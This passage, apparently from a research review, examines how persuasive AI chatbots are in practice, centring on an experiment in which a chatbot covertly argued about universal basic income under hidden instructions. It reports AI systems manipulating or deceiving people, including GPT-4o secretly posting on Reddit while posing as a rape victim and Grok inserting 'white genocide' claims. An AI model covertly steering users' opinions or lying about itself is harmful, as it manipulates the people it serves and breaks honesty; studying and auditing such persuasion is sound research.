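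Even a good experiment doesn't measure how many people will have such conversations or what those conversations will replace. Hackenburg and colleagues note that what they replace matters for estimating a model's net effect. By their figures, a chatbot conversation adds about 6 points of persuasion if it replaces a talk with a professional canvasser, and about 13 if the person would otherwise not have discussed the issue.

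## From assigned conversations to ordinary use

Nearly everyone in these experiments read a text or talked to a model because a researcher paid them to. In ordinary life, most people never see a given text, and those who do may forget it or hear from the other side. A rough estimate of the effect on a whole population has to allow for this:

population effect = share of people exposed × average effect on them × share of the effect that lasts − effect of counter-messages

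Suppose Norbridge council puts a chatbot on its website to argue for the car-free street. In a trial, the chatbot raises support by 15 points, compared with 10 for the leaflet. Half of residents read the leaflet delivered to their homes, but only 2 per cent talk to the chatbot. If 40 per cent of each effect remains after a month, the leaflet raises average support in the town by 0.5 × 10 × 0.4, or 2 points. The chatbot raises it by 0.02 × 15 × 0.4, or 0.12 points.

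Local shopkeepers then deliver a leaflet against the closure. It reaches 30 per cent of residents and lowers their support by 5 points. Only 40 per cent of that drop lasts, so the lasting fall in average support across all residents is 0.6 points. Overall, support ends up 1.4 points higher than at the start if the council used its leaflet, and about half a point lower if it used only the chatbot.

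Ben Tappin, who worked on both of Hackenburg and colleagues' large persuasion studies, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that the size of a message's audience usually matters more than how persuasive it is. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The vaccine posts on Facebook were an example. The argument applies best to messages that compete for attention. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users already has an audience, so it mainly has to decide what the chatbot writes.

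### Where the multiplication fails

The formula has to use the effect on the people who are actually exposed. If the chatbot's visitors are mostly cyclists who already rate the closure at 95, the chatbot can't raise their support by 15 points, whatever happened in the trial.

The formula also treats people as either exposed or not. Ten conversations may have more effect than one, but probably not ten times as much. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media fade quickly and that they accumulate over repeated exposures, and it describes accumulation as an assumption. Residents may also repeat the chatbot's arguments to neighbours who never used it. And counter-messages aren't always independent, since the shopkeepers might not have printed a leaflet if the council hadn't.

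The share of the effect that lasts depends on when researchers measure it. About 40 per cent of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a much smaller share after five to ten months. Among the people who answered again, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero and left the models 1.5 points ahead.

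Researchers who can observe only the population effect have to work backwards. A standard formula for the persuasion rate, the share of people reached who change their behaviour, is

persuasion rate = (y₁ − y₀) ÷ (r × difference in exposure) ÷ (1 − y₀)

where y₁ and y₀ are the shares who take some action with and without the message, and r is the assumed reach. The last term leaves out people who would have acted anyway. *Blameocracy* (2025) applies this formula to political rhetoric that assigns blame and its effect on donations. If the rhetoric could have reached everyone in a county, the persuasion rate is 0.94 per cent. If it could have reached only a tenth of them, the rate is about 9.45 per cent. The same data can therefore make a message look feeble or fairly powerful, depending on an assumption about who saw it.

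### Getting people to listen

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues called exposure a "critical bottleneck" because it was unclear whether people would sustain demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey. The few available figures suggest most won't. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, reports that 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

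Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that one campaign in the American midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7 per cent of the people it targeted replied. Of those, 10 to 20 per cent stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most 0.34 per cent of everyone targeted. Even if the chatbot moved those people by 10 points, the average across everyone it texted would shift by about 0.03 points.

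Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that making a language model persuasive is easier than getting people's attention. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is real but small for a technology that writes almost for free, presumably because campaigns still have to pay to reach people.

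Tadepalli goes further and argues that there is no sign of AI persuasion working in the real world. Some of the evidence for this is weak. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts for the midterms, about 90 per cent of it by Republicans, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But the failure of AI-generated adverts is little evidence about whether conversations with AI persuade people. If the adverts ran before the last polls, those polls would already include some of their effect. And nobody could detect a half-point effect when the polls were off by four points for other reasons.

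Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. This is better evidence that fake accounts struggle to find an audience, but the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and it dates from 2024, when models were less persuasive.

AI has persuaded people outside a survey in at least one case. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. The model's accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds, compared with about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, which was based on people's ratings. On Reddit, the model also lied about itself, for example by posing as a rape victim,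 which most laboratory studies wouldn't allow.

This shows that the laboratory results can carry over to a public forum, but people go to ChangeMyView looking for arguments, so getting them to read one was not an obstacle. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects elsewhere, and puts current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, which he defines broadly enough to include capturing attention. Under that definition, a model that is more persuasive than a professional once a conversation starts could still rank lower because it is much worse at starting one.

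### Eight weeks of passing mentions

A company that runs a popular chatbot can get around the attention problem because its users are already talking to the chatbot. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the psychologist Jacob Teeny imagines someone asking a chatbot about dinner and being told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. In May 2025, Grok briefly inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

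*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a subtler version of this. The researchers built a chatbot service and emailed about 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 joined. The service ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option, and had the usual features, such as web search and voice. For four weeks, participants earned money for tasks such as planning trips, to get them used to the chatbot and build their trust in it.

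The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks. The stealth group (1,422 people) had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The control group (1,106) had the same chatbot without the instructions. The third group (632) also had the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

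Under the hidden instructions, the chatbot could bring up basic income only when a conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, and at most once per conversation, with one or two sentences of argument. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it comes up naturally in everyday conversation and few people have firm views on it.

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter a mention, but after five weeks only a third had. So they added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and home-page suggestions for conversations about money and the economy. All three groups got both features. By the end, 60 per cent of the stealth group had seen at least one mention. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without the changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

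The researchers had tested the instructions on 100 real messages from the first four weeks. In that test, the chatbot raised basic income 30 per cent of the time when told to argue for it and 23 per cent when told to argue against it. In live use, it did so in only about 3.4 per cent of the stealth group's conversations. Participants may have written about the economy more often in the first four weeks, when some of the paid tasks involved researching economic data.

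These are the effects on opinion in the direction the chatbot argued, and on how participants saw the chatbot:

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on paying everyone $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
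| "Trying to persuade me" (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

Velez and colleagues had planned to test only for movement in the predicted direction. On that test the stealth effect is statistically significant, but its 95 per cent interval just touches zero. They detected no effect in any of seven weekly surveys and found no clear sign of one building up over time. The effect of the overt conversation was about ten times as large as the stealth effect.

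### What exposure explains

Four in ten people in the stealth group never saw a mention, so part of the gap must be due to exposure. If those people didn't change their minds at all, the average effect on the rest was

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

This is still only about a sixth of the overt effect. Exposing everyone would have raised the stealth effect by about 0.02, but the gap to be explained is about 0.32.

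In a stricter calculation, Velez and colleagues count only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, not every mention. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the share with at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing by 0.51 instead of 0.60 gives 0.068 (interval 0.00 to 0.14), or about a fifth of the overt effect.

Both divisions assume that the hidden instructions affected opinions only through the conversations that count as exposure. If the chatbot also slanted its answers about welfare without naming basic income, the result would be too high. Both divisions also assume that the instructions never prevented a conversation that would otherwise have happened. The result applies only to people who saw the argument because of the instructions. These people chose to talk about jobs and money, and others might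 respond differently.

Most of the gap therefore has some other cause. One possible cause is how much people read about basic income. The sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in the overt one. But people in the stealth group who saw any mentions had nearly four such conversations on average, so by a rough calculation they read about 200 words on the subject over the eight weeks. The overt conversation probably contained more argument than its 212 words suggest, because this count leaves out sentences that don't name the policy. The same number of words may also have less effect when people read them a sentence or two at a time, in answers to questions about something else.

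Timing may also explain part of the gap between the overt and stealth effects. The survey asked for opinions minutes after the overt conversation, while someone in the stealth group might have seen their last mention weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, the stealth effect was 0.099, or 0.14 after correcting for exposure, about two-fifths of the overt effect. For openings in the previous seven days, the corrected figure was 0.087. Velez and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the main results, and people who had just been talking about the economy may differ from the rest, but the pattern suggests that fading explains a good part of the gap. People who had just finished an openly persuasive conversation may also have been more inclined to give the answer it was meant to produce.

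More frequent exposure didn't seem to increase persuasion. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the topic would come up. In the stealth group, the third with the highest predictions had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but the effect on their opinions was no larger. This is weak evidence against a dose effect. If every persuasive conversation shifted opinions by the same amount, the effects in these two subgroups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too little for this experiment to detect reliably.

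The chatbot itself could persuade people. In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, one conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. A test on the service itself is more informative because it also used hidden instructions. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had hidden instructions to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health and to give the others a balanced account. The first group's opinions were then 0.168 standard deviations more favourable than the second group's (interval 0.095 to 0.240). The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared by nine weeks.

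So a hidden instruction can work on this service when people are sure to discuss the topic. But the test doesn't show that the basic income instructions were well written. The social media instructions let the chatbot argue at length and told it to leave out the harms, whereas the later basic income instructions allowed only a sentence or two in passing.

### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

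Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate how much language models persuade people in ordinary use, because the experiments measure what happens once a persuasive conversation begins, and such conversations are rare in ordinary use. In one week of September 2026, about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01 per cent the user asked for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own service, fewer than 1 per cent of conversations concerned the midterms.

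A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of people. Basic income came up in about 3.4 per cent of the stealth group's conversations but reached 60 per cent of its members. At a rate of 0.51 per cent, someone who has ten conversations a week would have two or three a year about elections. But people already interested in politics probably have most of these conversations, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

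The experiment covered one issue that few people feel strongly about. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. This is plausible for the effect of each mention, but people may raise some of those issues themselves, which would give a chatbot more chances to influence them. On the other hand, participants were paid, which gave them a reason to keep using the chatbot that ordinary users lack. But they knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have put them on guard.

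A more serious objection is that the experiment tested only one kind of covert persuasion, in which a chatbot slipped a topic into conversations about something else. A company could instead slant its chatbot's answers to questions people already ask by choosing which facts or sources to include. Everyone who asked those questions would be exposed, and for longer than a sentence or two. GPT-4o's ordinary historical summaries may already shift opinion slightly, although Shu and colleagues' evidence was fragile. A company could also train a model to persuade instead of adding a paragraph to its instructions. Velez and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

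People can also openly ask to be persuaded, as they do on ChangeMyView. Someone who asks a chatbot to make the best case for a candidate is in much the same position as a participant in a survey experiment, so the larger effects are the relevant ones. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 British adults, found that talking to a model made people considerably more likely to act for a cause, including by signing a real petition with their name and email address.

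Even a small effect could decide a close election, since a shift of 1 percentage point among 50 million users would be half a million people. But the interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true shift could be zero. The stealth chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, while a company with a political aim would push everyone the same way. The direction might matter, since the effect was 0.057 standard deviations for people who started out against basic income and 0.022 for those who started out in favour, but this comparison was also made after the fact.

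A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise its topic more often or argue harder, and users might notice. Participants found even the restrained chatbot slightly more biased than the unmodified one (by 0.12 standard deviations) and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both by 0.11). They didn't use it significantly less during the experiment, when they were being paid.

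Outsiders could also catch a company by reading what its chatbot writes, which would be much easier than measuring what its users believe. Detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations takes about 14,000 people per group, by the sample-size formula for comparing two groups without adjusting for their earlier opinions. If the chatbot raised basic income in 3.4 per cent of ordinary conversations, an auditor who collected 100 of them would have about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one mention. The auditor would need to know which topic to look for and have conversations from an unmodified chatbot to show how often the topic comes up anyway.
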